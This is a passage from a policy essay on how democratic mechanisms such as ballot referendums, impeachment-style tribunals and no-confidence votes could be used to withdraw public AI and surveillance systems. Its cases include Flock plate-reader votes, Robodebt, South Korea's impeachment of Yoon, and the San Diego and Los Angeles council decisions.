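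In the unofficial count, 25,436 people voted against continued use and 21,673 voted for it, or 54% to 46%. The count was complete for Galveston County but not for Harris County, which contains a small part of the city. The next day, *League City to remove Flock license plate cameras* (Spurs, 2026) reported that the city was moving to end the programme.

League City set no quorum, but the result would almost certainly have met one. The votes against the cameras would have missed a 25% floor only if the city had more than 101,744 registered voters, or 85% of its 120,000 residents. The 47,109 total votes on the question would have missed a 50% turnout quorum only if the city had more than 94,218 registered voters, or 79% of residents. Neither figure is plausible, because roughly a fifth of Americans are children and many adults do not register.

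A resident could believe every police statistic about the cameras and still vote "no" because the loss of privacy was too great. That is a proper question for voters, since only they are entitled to say how much surveillance they will accept. Because the ballot question was not about whether the cameras solved crimes, the result is not evidence that the cameras failed.

### York's vote, and what binds officials afterwards

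York, Maine, voted on the same day to remove its four cameras. Residents signed a petition, and the Select Board, the elected body that runs the town, put the question on the ballot after a public hearing, according to The Pulse of NH's *Referendum On Flock Cameras In York. Maine*. The measure ordered the town to decommission and remove the cameras and required voters' approval for any future installation of surveillance technology.

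That second rule changes what happens if nobody acts. In League City, opponents of a new surveillance system would have to persuade the council to refuse it or to hold another vote, whereas in York, supporters have to win a vote before the town can install one. A drafter who copies this rule should define "surveillance technology" carefully, because a broad definition could require a public vote on a security camera for the library.

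York covered its cameras before the vote, while League City kept its cameras running. Covering them stops the town from collecting data with a system that voters may reject, and lets residents see how the police manage without it. But it also lets a minority of residents interrupt a service for months by signing a petition. If the sudden loss of a system could endanger people, the safer rule is to keep it running and hold the vote quickly.

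Lipton (2026) writes in *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* that voters "overwhelmingly" decided against these devices. The article is for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that campaigns to eliminate them. The 54% vote in League City was a clear win but not an overwhelming one.

In Auburn, Maine, residents petitioned to ban Flock cameras after the city had stopped paying for them. *Local efforts to ban Flock cameras gain steam* (Davis, 2026) reports that they submitted more than 1,800 signatures in July 2026 and needed 1,568. Once the city verified the signatures, the council could enact the ban itself or send it to the voters. Enacting it directly saves the cost of an election when councillors already agree with the petition.

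In 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, strengthened the city's ban on official use of facial recognition. Slashdot's *Portland, Maine Votes in Favor of Facial Recognition Ban* notes that nobody could change the measure for at least five years. Such a restriction prevents a council from quietly bringing a system back, but it also prevents the council from correcting a badly drafted ban. Five years is a long time in AI, so a shorter restriction, with an exception for changes that voters approve, would give most of the protection at less risk.

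Popular votes on these systems remain rare. By 22 October 2026, the Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, had counted 284 local governments that had cancelled plate-reader contracts, nearly all apparently without a ballot. The Texas cities of Kyle and Laredo plan to vote on their cameras in May. Voters decide far more often on data centres. On 3 November they favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

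### What changes when the subject is a system

Recall rules assume a person who holds an office, can answer critics and will have a successor. An AI system has no rival candidate, but if it is removed, its work must be done another way or left undone. Removing League City's cameras returns police to other methods. If a system that screens benefit claims is removed, caseworkers might check every claim or a random sample. The ballot paper should name the replacement method, its cost and its known error rates, because voters cannot sensibly reject a system without knowing the alternative.

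The question needs careful wording. League City asked about a technology used for one purpose, so a "no" also covers fixed plate readers from other companies. Read literally, the question does not cover readers on police cars. If it had named only Flock, the city could have bought the same cameras from a competitor. A question about "AI in policing" would have been too broad for anyone to say what the answer required. A new Texas rule, set out in the Texas Secretary of State's *Election Advisory No. 2026-06* (2026), requires every ballot proposition to be definite, certain and neutral on its face. Voters can ask the state to review some propositions against that standard, but not an advisory question written by a council.

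The effect of a floor also depends on what a "yes" vote means. In an ordinary recall "yes" means removal, but in League City it meant keeping the cameras. A drafter there who copied Taiwan's rule as "at least 25% must vote yes" would have made the cameras harder to keep, not harder to remove. The rule should refer to "votes to end use", however the ballot paper labels them.

The Venice Commission considers it essential that an official facing recall has an adequate chance to explain the conduct at issue. A classifier cannot do this, so someone must speak for it. The deploying body knows the system best, but its managers may be defending their own decision to buy it. The city could give the deploying body and the petitioners a page each in the voters' guide, and have an independent auditor supply the error rates, the test dates and the number of people the system has wrongly flagged.

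The supplier has its own reasons to campaign. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that kept their drivers self-employed, and won with 59% of the vote. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a state may not forbid companies to spend money on ballot measures, so an American city cannot ban a supplier's campaign, but it can require prompt disclosure of who paid for the advertisements. Other countries can limit spending, and a drafter there should set the same limit for both sides.

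Money is only part of a supplier's influence. Citing emails between Flock and Maine police departments, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How a surveillance company pitched itself to Maine police and enlisted officers* that the company drew officers into its sales effort. Voters tend to trust a police officer's opinion of a police tool more than a vendor's. Officers should be free to give evidence about how a system performs, but the city should publish their contacts with the supplier and forbid campaigning on paid time.

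The bar on repeat votes also needs an exception. In Taiwan, a legislator who survives a recall vote cannot face another for the rest of the term, which makes sense because the same person remains in office. But a supplier can replace the model behind a public service within weeks of a vote. A two-year bar, for example, should therefore lapse if an update significantly changes what the system does or whom it flags.

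### Burke's trustee, and whether the objection fits software

The classic case against recall comes from Edmund Burke, who told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them "his judgment" as well as his industry. On this view, a member of Parliament is a trustee who listens to argument and decides for the whole nation, even when constituents disagree. The threat of removal mid-term would push members towards whatever is currently popular. They might, for example, oppose a flood defence that costs money now but would save lives in twenty years.

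There is evidence that the threat of recall changes behaviour. In 2016 campaigners announced that they would try to recall Aaron Persky, a California judge who had angered the public by sentencing a student to six months in jail for sexual assault. The political scientists Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso studied sentencing in six of the state's counties and found that immediately after the announcement, judges became markedly harsher towards defendants who had nothing to do with the Persky case.

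Critics also say that recall gives people who lost an election a second chance. Peru is the usual example because it held more than 5,000 recall votes against officials in 747 municipalities between 1997 and 2013. Welp (2016) found that defeated candidates were often behind the campaigns. Opponents of Taiwan's 2025 recalls made the same complaint, since the governing party had lost its legislative majority the year before, though the organisers saw themselves as defending the country.

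Burke's argument is weaker for an official who carries out decisions than for one who debates them. The Venice Commission accepts that recall conflicts with the free mandate, the principle that representatives may vote as they think right, but holds that this principle does not protect the executive. It considers the recall of mayors acceptable, though exceptional, where voters elect them directly and the law guards against misuse. The Constitutional Court of Colombia goes further, describing mayors and governors as having a "programmatic mandate", under which they promise a programme when they stand for election and voters may remove them for not carrying it out.

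The Colombian idea fits software much better than Burke's does. A public body adopts a fraud classifier to do a stated job at a stated level of accuracy, not for its independent judgement about the public good, and voters can ask whether it has done that job. The fear of recall also cannot make a classifier timid or vain.

That fear can still affect the people who run the system. Like the judges who gave harsher sentences, a department that expects a vote in March could change its behavior beforehand. In January it could raise the score needed for a referral, so that the system refers fewer claimants during the campaign, and then lower it again in April. The city can guard against this by freezing the system's settings once officials certify the petition, except for urgent repairs, and by publishing the log of earlier changes.

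In procurement, the organised loser could be a company that failed to win the contract and pays people to collect signatures against the winner's product. Asking voters about the technology rather than about one company's product, as League City did, removes most of the incentive, because a "no" would shut out the rival too. Political opponents might still use a vote on software to embarrass a mayor. League City seems to have avoided this, since Long saw residents of all political views on each side.

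Burke's argument that decisions should follow from evidence and debate does apply here, because many voters will have neither the time nor the information to judge a statistical model. League City's residents could understand roughly what a roadside camera does, and nearly all drivers there had passed one. Few people outside a benefits office know what a fraud score measures or how often it is wrong, and most voters will never be investigated because of one. A popular vote therefore suits a camera network much better than a system that screens benefit claims.

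## Withdrawal for proven fault: impeachment

In an impeachment, the people who decide on removal must first hear evidence on stated charges. Impeachment therefore works better than a popular vote for faults that most voters will never notice, such as a hidden error in benefit screening. An impeachment is also harder to win, because somebody has to prove the fault.

In a typical impeachment, a constitution or statute defines the offences, one body makes the accusation, and a different body judges it. A high voting threshold, most often two-thirds, stops a bare majority from removing an opponent. Some countries suspend the accused while the case runs. If the second body upholds the charge, the accused loses office, but prison or a fine usually requires a separate criminal trial.

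### The American and South Korean models

In the United States, politicians both bring and judge an impeachment, while in South Korea a court judges it. *The Comparative Constitutional Law of Presidential Impeachment* (Ginsburg, Huq and Landau, 2021) describes both systems in detail.

| Stage | US president | South Korean president |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors" | A grave violation of the constitution or other laws in official duties |
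| Accuser | House of Representatives, by simple majority | National Assembly, by two-thirds of all members |
| While the case runs | The president stays in office | The president is suspended and the prime minister takes over |
| Judge | Senate, by two-thirds of members present | Constitutional Court, by at least six of nine justices |
| Successor | The vice president serves out the term | Voters elect a new president within 60 days |

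The US Senate has never removed a president. It came closest in 1868, when senators voted 35–19 against Andrew Johnson, one vote short of removing him. All eight officials it had removed by 2020 were judges. The Constitution sets no standard of proof, so each senator decides how much evidence is enough, and the Supreme Court has refused to review the result.

South Korea has removed two presidents since 2017. The second, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. The first impeachment motion failed on 7 December because most of Yoon's party walked out and only 195 members voted, five fewer than the 200 needed. On 14 December the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, which immediately suspended him from office.

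The Constitutional Court then held two preliminary sessions and 11 hearings and questioned 16 witnesses, according to the news service Korea Pro. It ruled on 4 April 2025, 111 days after the Assembly's vote. All eight sitting justices voted to remove Yoon. Their 114-page decision contained no dissent on the merits, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*. Yoon lost office immediately, and South Koreans elected a successor on 3 June. A district court was trying Yoon separately for insurrection, Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*.

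The same court has rejected two high-profile impeachments by the Assembly. In 2004 it reinstated President Roh Moo-hyun, holding that a violation justifies removal only if it is grave and removal is "necessary to rehabilitate the damaged constitutional order". In March 2025 it reinstated Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, whom the Assembly had impeached while he was acting president. JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025) reports that four justices thought Han had acted unconstitutionally by failing to appoint three justices whom the Assembly had chosen, but only one justice on the court voted to remove him.

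Han's case also shows that vacancies on the court make removal harder. Removal takes six votes no matter how many of the nine seats are filled, and the acting president had left three empty. An agency whose AI system faces a charge should have no part in appointing the people who will judge it.

### How often impeachment removes anyone

Politicians propose impeachment far more often than they achieve it. Ginsburg, Huq and Landau found at least 210 proposals against 128 heads of state in 61 countries between 1990 and 2018, including 25 in Ukraine. Ten heads of state lost office through impeachment, and another nine left before the process finished. Many proposals were never serious, since a legislator can win attention by proposing an impeachment that has no chance of passing.

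Ginsburg and colleagues contrast two views of what impeachment is for. On the "bad actor" view, it removes criminals and leaves everything else to elections. On the "political reset" view, which they favour for presidents, it also ends a deadlock when a president has lost nearly all support and can no longer govern. Brazil's Senate removed Dilma Rousseff in 2016 over an accounting manoeuvre that earlier presidents had also used. Paraguay's Congress removed Fernando Lugo in 2012 for "bad performance" without accusing him of a crime. Both presidents had already been deserted by their allies.

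The reset argument is about presidents with fixed terms, whom a legislature cannot otherwise dismiss. Ginsburg and colleagues found that every country that removed a president by impeachment counted as a full democracy two years later, although two countries' scores had slipped. This eases the worry about instability, but there were only ten cases. Ginsburg and colleagues also caution that impeachment rules affect how presidents behave beforehand, so the data cannot isolate the rules' effect.

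An AI system doesn't create this kind of deadlock. A fraud classifier has no veto or seats in the legislature, and the deploying body can usually stop using it at any time. The case for impeaching a system therefore rests on proven fault, especially where the deploying body knows of the fault and keeps using the system.

### Drafting a charge against an AI system

Existing impeachment clauses cover office-holders, and Albania's Constitutional Court found that the country's "virtual minister" was not one. A legislature would therefore have to create a new procedure by statute, or a city council would have to do so by local law where it has the power. The charge should concern the deploying body's use of the system, and it could take three forms.

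| Charge | What the accuser must prove | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful decisions | The system's method produces decisions that the law does not allow | The statute, the system's rules, legal advice |
| Error above a stated rate | A named error rate exceeded the limit set when the body approved the system | A random sample of cases that independent staff have decided again |
| Use beyond the mandate | Staff used the system for a purpose, or on people, that the approval did not cover | Logs, contracts, instructions to staff |

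For example, if a city approved a chatbot to answer housing questions and staff began using it to rank applicants for flats, the third charge would apply even if the rankings were accurate. The second charge works only if the approval specifies which error counts. In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, which group fared worse depended on the measure used.

A low threshold for accusation makes more sense here than in South Korea, where the two-thirds rule protects an elected president. A classifier has no electoral mandate to protect. The law could let a third of councillors, an equality body or a fixed number of affected people bring a charge. Ohnesorge (2021) proposes judging impeachment systems by whether they remove too many office-holders or too few. A low threshold risks wasting time on weak charges, but an investigator could dismiss those before a hearing.

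The investigator should be independent of the deploying body and the supplier. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which examined an unlawful system for raising welfare debts, recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and bias. It also said agencies should open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. To investigate a charge, such a body would need to see the system's logs, earlier settings and test results, and any legal advice about it.

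A city council would be a poor judge, since many of its members may have voted to buy the system. A tribunal of three, perhaps a judge, a statistician and someone who has worked in the service, could decide by majority. Ginsburg and colleagues argue that South Korea's court made Park Geun-hye's removal in 2017 more credible by upholding three charges and rejecting the rest.

The criminal standard of proof, "beyond reasonable doubt", exists mainly to keep innocent people out of prison. Australia's federal National Anti-Corruption Commission is a better model for withdrawing an AI system. Its report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the Commission makes findings on the balance of probabilities, meaning that a fact is more likely than not. The Commission follows a line of court decisions that require stronger evidence for more serious allegations. It also shows its proposed findings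 to the people concerned and considers their replies before it reports.

A charge about error rates needs a more exact rule. Suppose a system is approved on the condition that no more than 5% of its claim refusals are wrong. An auditor checks 400 refusals chosen at random and finds 28 wrong, or 7%. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of this size would contain 28 or more errors only about one time in 20, so the tribunal can be fairly confident that the system broke the limit. If the auditor finds 22 errors, or 5.5%, the evidence is much weaker, because a true rate of 5% would produce at least that many about one time in three. A tribunal that considered only whether the sample's rate was above 5% would uphold the charge in both cases. The law should fix the sample size and the required confidence before anyone brings a case.

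Whether to suspend the system while the tribunal considers the case depends on what would go wrong without it. A department can pause debt demands with little harm and send them later if the tribunal finds them lawful, but switching off software that helps to dispatch ambulances could kill someone. Automatic suspension would also let accusers stop a system merely by bringing charges. Han lost his powers for almost three months over charges that the court rejected. The tribunal itself should decide on suspension, within about a week, and should presume in favour of suspension when a system takes money from people or stops their payments.

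The official responsible for the system should answer the charge in person. The supplier can explain the technology, and people the system helps should also be able to give evidence. The official needs time to prepare, and a month would be reasonable. Lugo had only two hours to present his defence to Paraguay's Senate, and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights called the speed of his removal "unacceptable".

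If the tribunal upholds the charge, it should order the deploying body to stop using the system and not to resume without fresh approval. Otherwise the supplier could install the next version the following day, as a vice president takes over from a removed president. Of the 69 presidential and semi-presidential constitutions that address succession, 51 require a new election rather than allowing such a handover, and Ginsburg and colleagues prefer that rule because it lets voters choose again. The equivalent for an AI system is a new decision on whether to use one at all.

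### Robodebt

Robodebt was a simple automated calculation with no machine learning. It is a good test of the procedure because government lawyers had identified its central fault before the scheme began.

To find people who had under-reported their wages, the Department of Human Services, which paid Australian benefits, divided each person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year. It then compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. A person who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, would have a yearly income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the calculation implied A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of those fortnights. The department issued debts to claimants who could not disprove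 the undeclared income.

In November 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. A cabinet committee approved the robodebt scheme on 25 March 2015, and a pilot began in April. The Royal Commission later found that the proposal before the committee left out both averaging and the legal problem.

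The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and Human Services paused it in January 2017. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed.

In March 2019 a government solicitor advised that Madeleine Masterton, who was challenging her debt in the Federal Court, had a "very good" chance of winning. *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (InDaily, 2022) reports that the department dropped the debt, avoiding a court ruling on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, also advised that aspects of the method were unlawful.

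On 19 November 2019, news broke that the department would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Six days later, the government conceded the main points in another claimant's case, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. Five years had passed since the first legal advice. The scheme had recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people, SBS News reported. In 2020, the government cancelled the debts and agreed to repay the money.

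From April 2015, an accuser could have charged the department with making unlawful decisions. The charge would have needed only the statute and a description of the calculation, with no proof of bad faith. The 2014 advice would have strengthened the charge, but claimants did not know the advice existed.

A quick investigation would not have been enough, because the investigator would also have needed the whole file. The Ombudsman took about three months, roughly as long as South Korea's court took to decide Yoon's case, and reached the wrong answer. According to the Royal Commission, officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 advice, falsely explained that the scheme had changed since, and withheld the instructions on which the lawyers had based their advice. The commission recommended a legal duty on public servants to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and a charge procedure would need the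 same duty.

The tribunal would also have needed the power to rule after the department settled with a claimant, because dropping Masterton's debt ended her case but left the method in use for everyone else. A clearance like the Ombudsman's should not prevent a second charge when new evidence appears.

If it had worked as fast as the South Korean court, a tribunal with those powers could have received a charge in January 2017 and ruled by May, about 30 months before the department stopped averaging.

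Establishing who was to blame took much longer. In July 2023, after hearing 115 witnesses over 303 hours (preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023), the Royal Commission reported that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). A separate inquiry found that 12 public servants had breached their code of conduct 97 times (SBS News, *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*).

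The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four. It referred nobody for prosecution, because the admissible evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The scheme might never have stopped if the law had first required proof of personal guilt.

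### Whether a system can be guilty

Guilt normally requires someone who understood, or should have understood, what they were doing. A fraud classifier has no such understanding, cannot feel blame, and will not be deterred by the threat of removal. An opponent of impeachment could fairly object that trying a classifier is just for show and might distract the public from the officials who chose it.

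Impeachment tests whether someone is fit to keep a public trust, and leaves punishment to the criminal courts. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that impeachable offences arise from "the abuse or violation of some public trust". *Indispensable Remedy* (Healy, 2018) quotes James Madison's view that the country needed a defence against a president's "incapacity, negligence, or perfidy", and incapacity may be nobody's fault. The South Korean court also looks ahead, asking whether removal is needed to repair the constitutional order. A tribunal could similarly ask whether a city can safely keep relying on a classifier.

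This reply works for incapacity but not for negligence or perfidy, which only people can commit. If a classifier's error rate doubles after an update that nobody tested, the system is unfit and an official was negligent. The tribunal should rule on the system's fitness and send its evidence of negligence to whoever disciplines officials. Naming the charge after the department's use of the system would also make it harder for the department to blame the software.

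Unfitness can become a pretext for removal if the law does not define it. In 1997 opponents of Ecuador's president, Abdalá Bucaram, lacked the two-thirds majority for impeachment, so Congress declared him "mentally incapacitated" by 44 votes to 34. Ginsburg and colleagues say he was not incapacitated by any reasonable definition. The legal rules, error limits and permitted uses in an AI system's original approval would define fitness in terms that are harder for politicians to manipulate.

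### A lawful system that people do not want

A procedure that requires proven fault cannot be used to withdraw a system that obeys the law, stays within its error limits and does only its approved job, however much people dislike it. League City's plate readers might well have stayed in service under such a rule, because residents objected mainly on privacy grounds. To get the readers withdrawn, they would have had to look for a technical breach instead of arguing their real objection.

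Until 2013, only the Supreme Court of Honduras could remove a president, and only for a crime. By 2009 President Manuel Zelaya had lost the support of most of Congress, including much of his own party, but Congress could not legally remove him. Soldiers ousted him in a coup and put him on a plane to Costa Rica. Ginsburg and colleagues think the narrow rule probably contributed to the crisis. A dispute over a city's software would be far less serious, but a public with no lawful way to reject a system may well bring weak charges against it or sabotage it.

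One solution is to add a broader ground, such as loss of public confidence. Twenty of the 149 constitutions that Ginsburg and colleagues examined allow removal for general dissatisfaction with a head of state. George Mason proposed "maladministration" as a ground at the American constitutional convention of 1787, and Madison objected that the word was too vague. His objection is stronger when a tribunal decides the case. Three experts can decide whether an error rate exceeded 5%, but they have no special standing to say how much surveillance a city should accept. Voters or their representatives should make that decision through a separate procedure that requires no proof of fault.

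The fault procedure is still worth having alongside a vote because it can protect people whom a majority would ignore. In the imaginary city of 200,000 adults, the 12,000 benefit claimants lost the citywide vote, but they could win a charge of unlawful decisions without persuading other voters. Robodebt's victims were also a small minority, and Australian voters re-elected the government responsible for the scheme in May 2019, while it was still running.

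## Withdrawal by a representative body: votes of no confidence

Elected representatives can use a vote of no confidence to end an executive's authority without proving fault, so a similar vote could remove an AI system that is lawful but disliked. Such a vote also suits systems that most voters never see, such as a classifier that flags benefit fraud, because representatives can question the system's managers and take time to study its error rates.

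### How a confidence vote works

A prime minister in a parliamentary system governs only as long as parliament allows. Lento and Hazan (2022), in *The vote of no confidence*, call this vote arguably the defining feature of parliamentary democracy. An ordinary vote of no confidence removes the government without choosing a successor, while a constructive vote succeeds only if it also names one.

| Step | France (ordinary) | Germany (constructive) | Spain (constructive) |
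|---|---|---|---|
| Who may table a motion | A tenth of deputies | A quarter of members, or a party group of that size | A tenth of deputies |
| Wait before the vote | 48 hours | 48 hours | Five days |
| Votes needed | A majority of all deputies | A majority of all members, for a named successor | A majority of all deputies, for a named successor |
| Effect of abstaining | Helps the government | Helps the government | Helps the government |
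| What follows | The prime minister resigns and the president appoints another | The president dismisses the chancellor and appoints the successor | The king appoints the named candidate |

The wait gives absent members time to return and the government time to bargain. In all three countries the motion needs a majority of all members, so members who abstain or stay away help the government. Britain counts only the members who vote. On 28 March 1979 James Callaghan's government lost by 311 votes to 310 and had to call an election. The House of Commons had 635 seats, so under the French rule the motion would have needed 318 votes and failed.

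On 2 December 2024, French Prime Minister Michel Barnier tried to pass a social security budget without a vote in the National Assembly, which the constitution allows unless deputies then bring down the government. Two days later they did, by 331 votes, with 288 required. The votes came from the left and the far-right National Rally, two blocs that could not have governed together. President Emmanuel Macron took nine days to appoint François Bayrou as the next prime minister, and the Assembly voted him out the following September.

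In the Weimar Republic, parties that agreed on little else combined to bring down governments they could not replace. West Germany's 1949 constitution was designed to prevent this. Under Article 67, the Bundestag can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. An attempt to replace Willy Brandt failed by two votes in 1972. In October 1982, the Bundestag replaced Helmut Schmidt with Helmut Kohl by 256 votes, seven more than necessary.

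Agreeing on a replacement does not guarantee that the replacement can do the job. Spain's parliament replaced Mariano Rajoy with Pedro Sánchez on 1 June 2018, a week after a court found that Rajoy's party had profited from a corruption scheme. The vote was 180 to 169, with one abstention. Sánchez's own party held only 84 of the 350 seats, and some of the parties that had voted for him did not support his budget. Parliament rejected it in February 2019, and Sánchez called an election.

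### How often these votes succeed

Williams (2011) found in *Unsuccessful Success?* that only about 5% of no-confidence motions in 20 advanced parliamentary democracies since 1960 had ended a government. Williams argues that opposition parties table motions they expect to lose because the debate lets them look more competent than the government. *Cabinet reshuffles and parliamentary no confidence motions* likewise notes that most motions come from the opposition and serve to publicise a government's failings.

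The 5% figure probably understates the power of the procedure, since a prime minister who expects to lose may resign or give way before the vote. It is also a poor forecast for votes on AI systems. Members of a governing party who vote against their own government may lose their posts and face an election, but they risk much less by voting to end a contract for cameras.

The evidence that the constructive vote makes governments last longer is weaker than often assumed. *Constitutional power and competing risks*, which covers Eastern and Western Europe, found that the constitutional rules for ending a cabinet strongly affect how long governments survive. But the constructive vote is only one of those rules, which also include a president's power to dismiss a cabinet. Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson, in *Government Termination and Government Stability*, argue that the constructive vote favours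 stability because opponents need both an absolute majority and an agreed alternative. Germany's experience seems to support this, but its electoral law also keeps most small parties out of parliament, which makes stable coalitions easier to form.

The political scientist Reuven Hazan points out that Belgium and Israel adopted the constructive vote long after they became parliamentary democracies, which makes them useful tests of its effects. Neither became notably stable. Belgium took 541 days to form a government after its 2010 election. Israel adopted the full constructive form in 2014 and then held five elections between April 2019 and November 2022, because its parliament repeatedly dissolved itself, failed to agree on a government or missed a budget deadline. The constructive vote makes it harder to end a government through a vote of no confidence, but governments can still end in other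 ways.

Germany's rule that parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing a successor can prevent a gap in authority. Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024, and in December he lost a confidence vote he had called to bring about an early election. Because no rival majority had formed behind another chancellor, the rule kept Scholz in office until after the election, though he could no longer pass much legislation.

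### San Diego's change of mind

On 16 November 2026, San Diego's city council ended police use of about 500 streetlight cameras with Flock plate readers, in something close to an ordinary vote of no confidence. The city's TRUST Ordinance requires the council to review surveillance technologies every year, and members can cancel one without finding that anyone has broken a rule.

For three years the council had voted to keep the cameras. It approved them 6–3 in 2023. In November 2025 the city's Privacy Advisory Board recommended that police stop using them unless the department took several steps, such as getting Flock to attest in writing that it followed city policy, according to OB Rag's *Will San Diego Keep its 500 License Plate Readers Around the City?* (2025). A week later a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the board, 10News reported. The full council renewed the authorisation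 that December, although most speakers at the meeting urged it not to, according to Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025). In June 2026 a majority again voted to continue the contract.

On 13 October Councilmember Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the cameras, withdrew his support. McWhinney (2026), in *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority*, treated that switch as decisive. Whitburn cited fear of the federal immigration crackdown. He said many people worried that the authorities were using the cameras in it, and that parents were afraid to take their children to school. On 21 October the council's Budget and Government Efficiency Committee voted unanimously to end the contract, but the full council still had to agree, and Mayor Todd Gloria could veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's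 use of Flock ALPR*).

On 12 November, news broke that police had used the cameras in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly involved. Councilmembers Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert withdrew their support. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a public radio report republished by an immigrant rights group that campaigned against the cameras, quotes Campillo as saying that his support had "never been unconditional". His switch produced a likely 6–3 majority, enough to override a veto. The next day Gloria, who in October had said that limiting plate readers made life easier for criminals, promised not to veto a decision to end the programme, saying that Flock and the city's use of it had "clearly lost public trust".

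The council president brought the annual review forward from December, and the council voted 7–0, with two members absent. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) recounts that by noon the next day every officer had lost access except two administrators who were shutting the system down.

The police might have won a hearing that required proof of fault. They said their policy allowed them to use plate readers to investigate specific allegations of officer misconduct, and that internal affairs had done so in six cases. A tribunal would have had to decide whether the policy covered tracking the victim. The council could accept the police's reading and still conclude that it no longer wanted to give them this power. It also acted before anyone carried out the audit Campillo demanded, so its decision is evidence of lost trust but not of how widespread misuse was.

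Members could also deal with each system separately, whereas a parliament that removes a government usually loses even the ministers it liked. According to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), the council voted 5–2 to cancel the authorisation for Smart Streetlights and renewed dozens of other police technologies at the same meeting.

Such a vote does not bind later decisions. An earlier network of about 3,000 streetlight cameras was switched off in 2020 after a similar campaign, but the council approved the Flock cameras three years later.

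The city council of Flagstaff, Arizona, voted unanimously on 16 December 2025 to end its contract with Flock Safety and switch off all 32 cameras at once. In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Flagstaff deactivates all 32 Flock Safety cameras following council vote* (2025), Mayor Becky Daggett says the decision was "no reflection" on the police and that members thought the technology could be very useful. The council had doubts about the company, and it was not satisfied by the police's earlier decisions to cut data retention from 30 days to 14 and restrict outside access.

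### Why nine votes to six lost in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, most council members voted to stop a police camera pilot, but it went ahead. The pilot called for mounting 30 plate-reading cameras on streetlights in the west San Fernando Valley for three months, at no cost to the city. The Board of Police Commissioners, the appointed body that oversees the police department, approved the pilot in September 2026.

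The city charter makes a board's decision final unless the council intervenes. The text published by the Los Angeles City Clerk (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The council has five of its regular meeting days to take jurisdiction, by a two-thirds vote.
2. It then has 21 calendar days to veto the decision, again by a two-thirds vote. If it does not, the decision becomes final.
3. Except in planning cases, it cannot amend the decision. A veto sends the matter back to the board, which can decide again.

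A two-thirds vote requires ten of the council's 15 members, however many are present, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the board. The council took jurisdiction on 6 October by 10–4, the minimum it needed. *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) names the council president, Marqueece Harris-Dawson, as one of the two sponsors of that motion. On 27 October, the last of the 21 days, the council voted 9–6 for a veto, one vote short of the number needed to stop the pilot. *Divided LA Council Moves Ahead with ALPR Pilot Program* (2026) lists Harris-Dawson among the six members who voted against the veto.

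The outcome depended on which side needed the votes.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result with nine members against the pilot and six for it |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the council can stop it | 8 to stop it | The pilot stops |
| Two-thirds of the council can stop it (the Los Angeles rule) | 10 to stop it | The pilot goes ahead |
| A majority of the council must approve it | 8 to approve it | The pilot stops |

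Giving a council "the power to veto" an AI system therefore settles very little unless the drafter also specifies what happens when the vote falls short or never takes place. In Los Angeles, the board's decision stood by default, and the police department needed the support of only six elected members to keep its pilot.

The high threshold is defensible because a council that could easily overrule a technical board might do favours for an AI supplier. The Los Angeles Times article *City Council's political trump card raises abuse of power accusations* (2014) explains that voters gave the council power over commission decisions in 1991, and that a later rewrite of the charter limited it. George Kieffer, who led one of the commissions that rewrote the charter, said a veto should be "a pretty extraordinary act". The newspaper counted at least 22 decisions that the council had overturned or altered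 in five years, including one about a garden wall. Some of the people who benefited were political donors.

That argument supports a high threshold for rewriting a board's decision to suit someone, but it is much less persuasive when the council only wants to stop the police from watching more roads. The ban on amendments also made compromise harder. Councilmember Hugo Soto-Martinez, who led the case for a veto, wanted an independent audit of past data use, board oversight of data sharing and tighter limits on staff access. The council could not attach those conditions to the pilot, so it could only send the whole plan back and hope the board adopted them.

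### Drafting a motion to end an AI system

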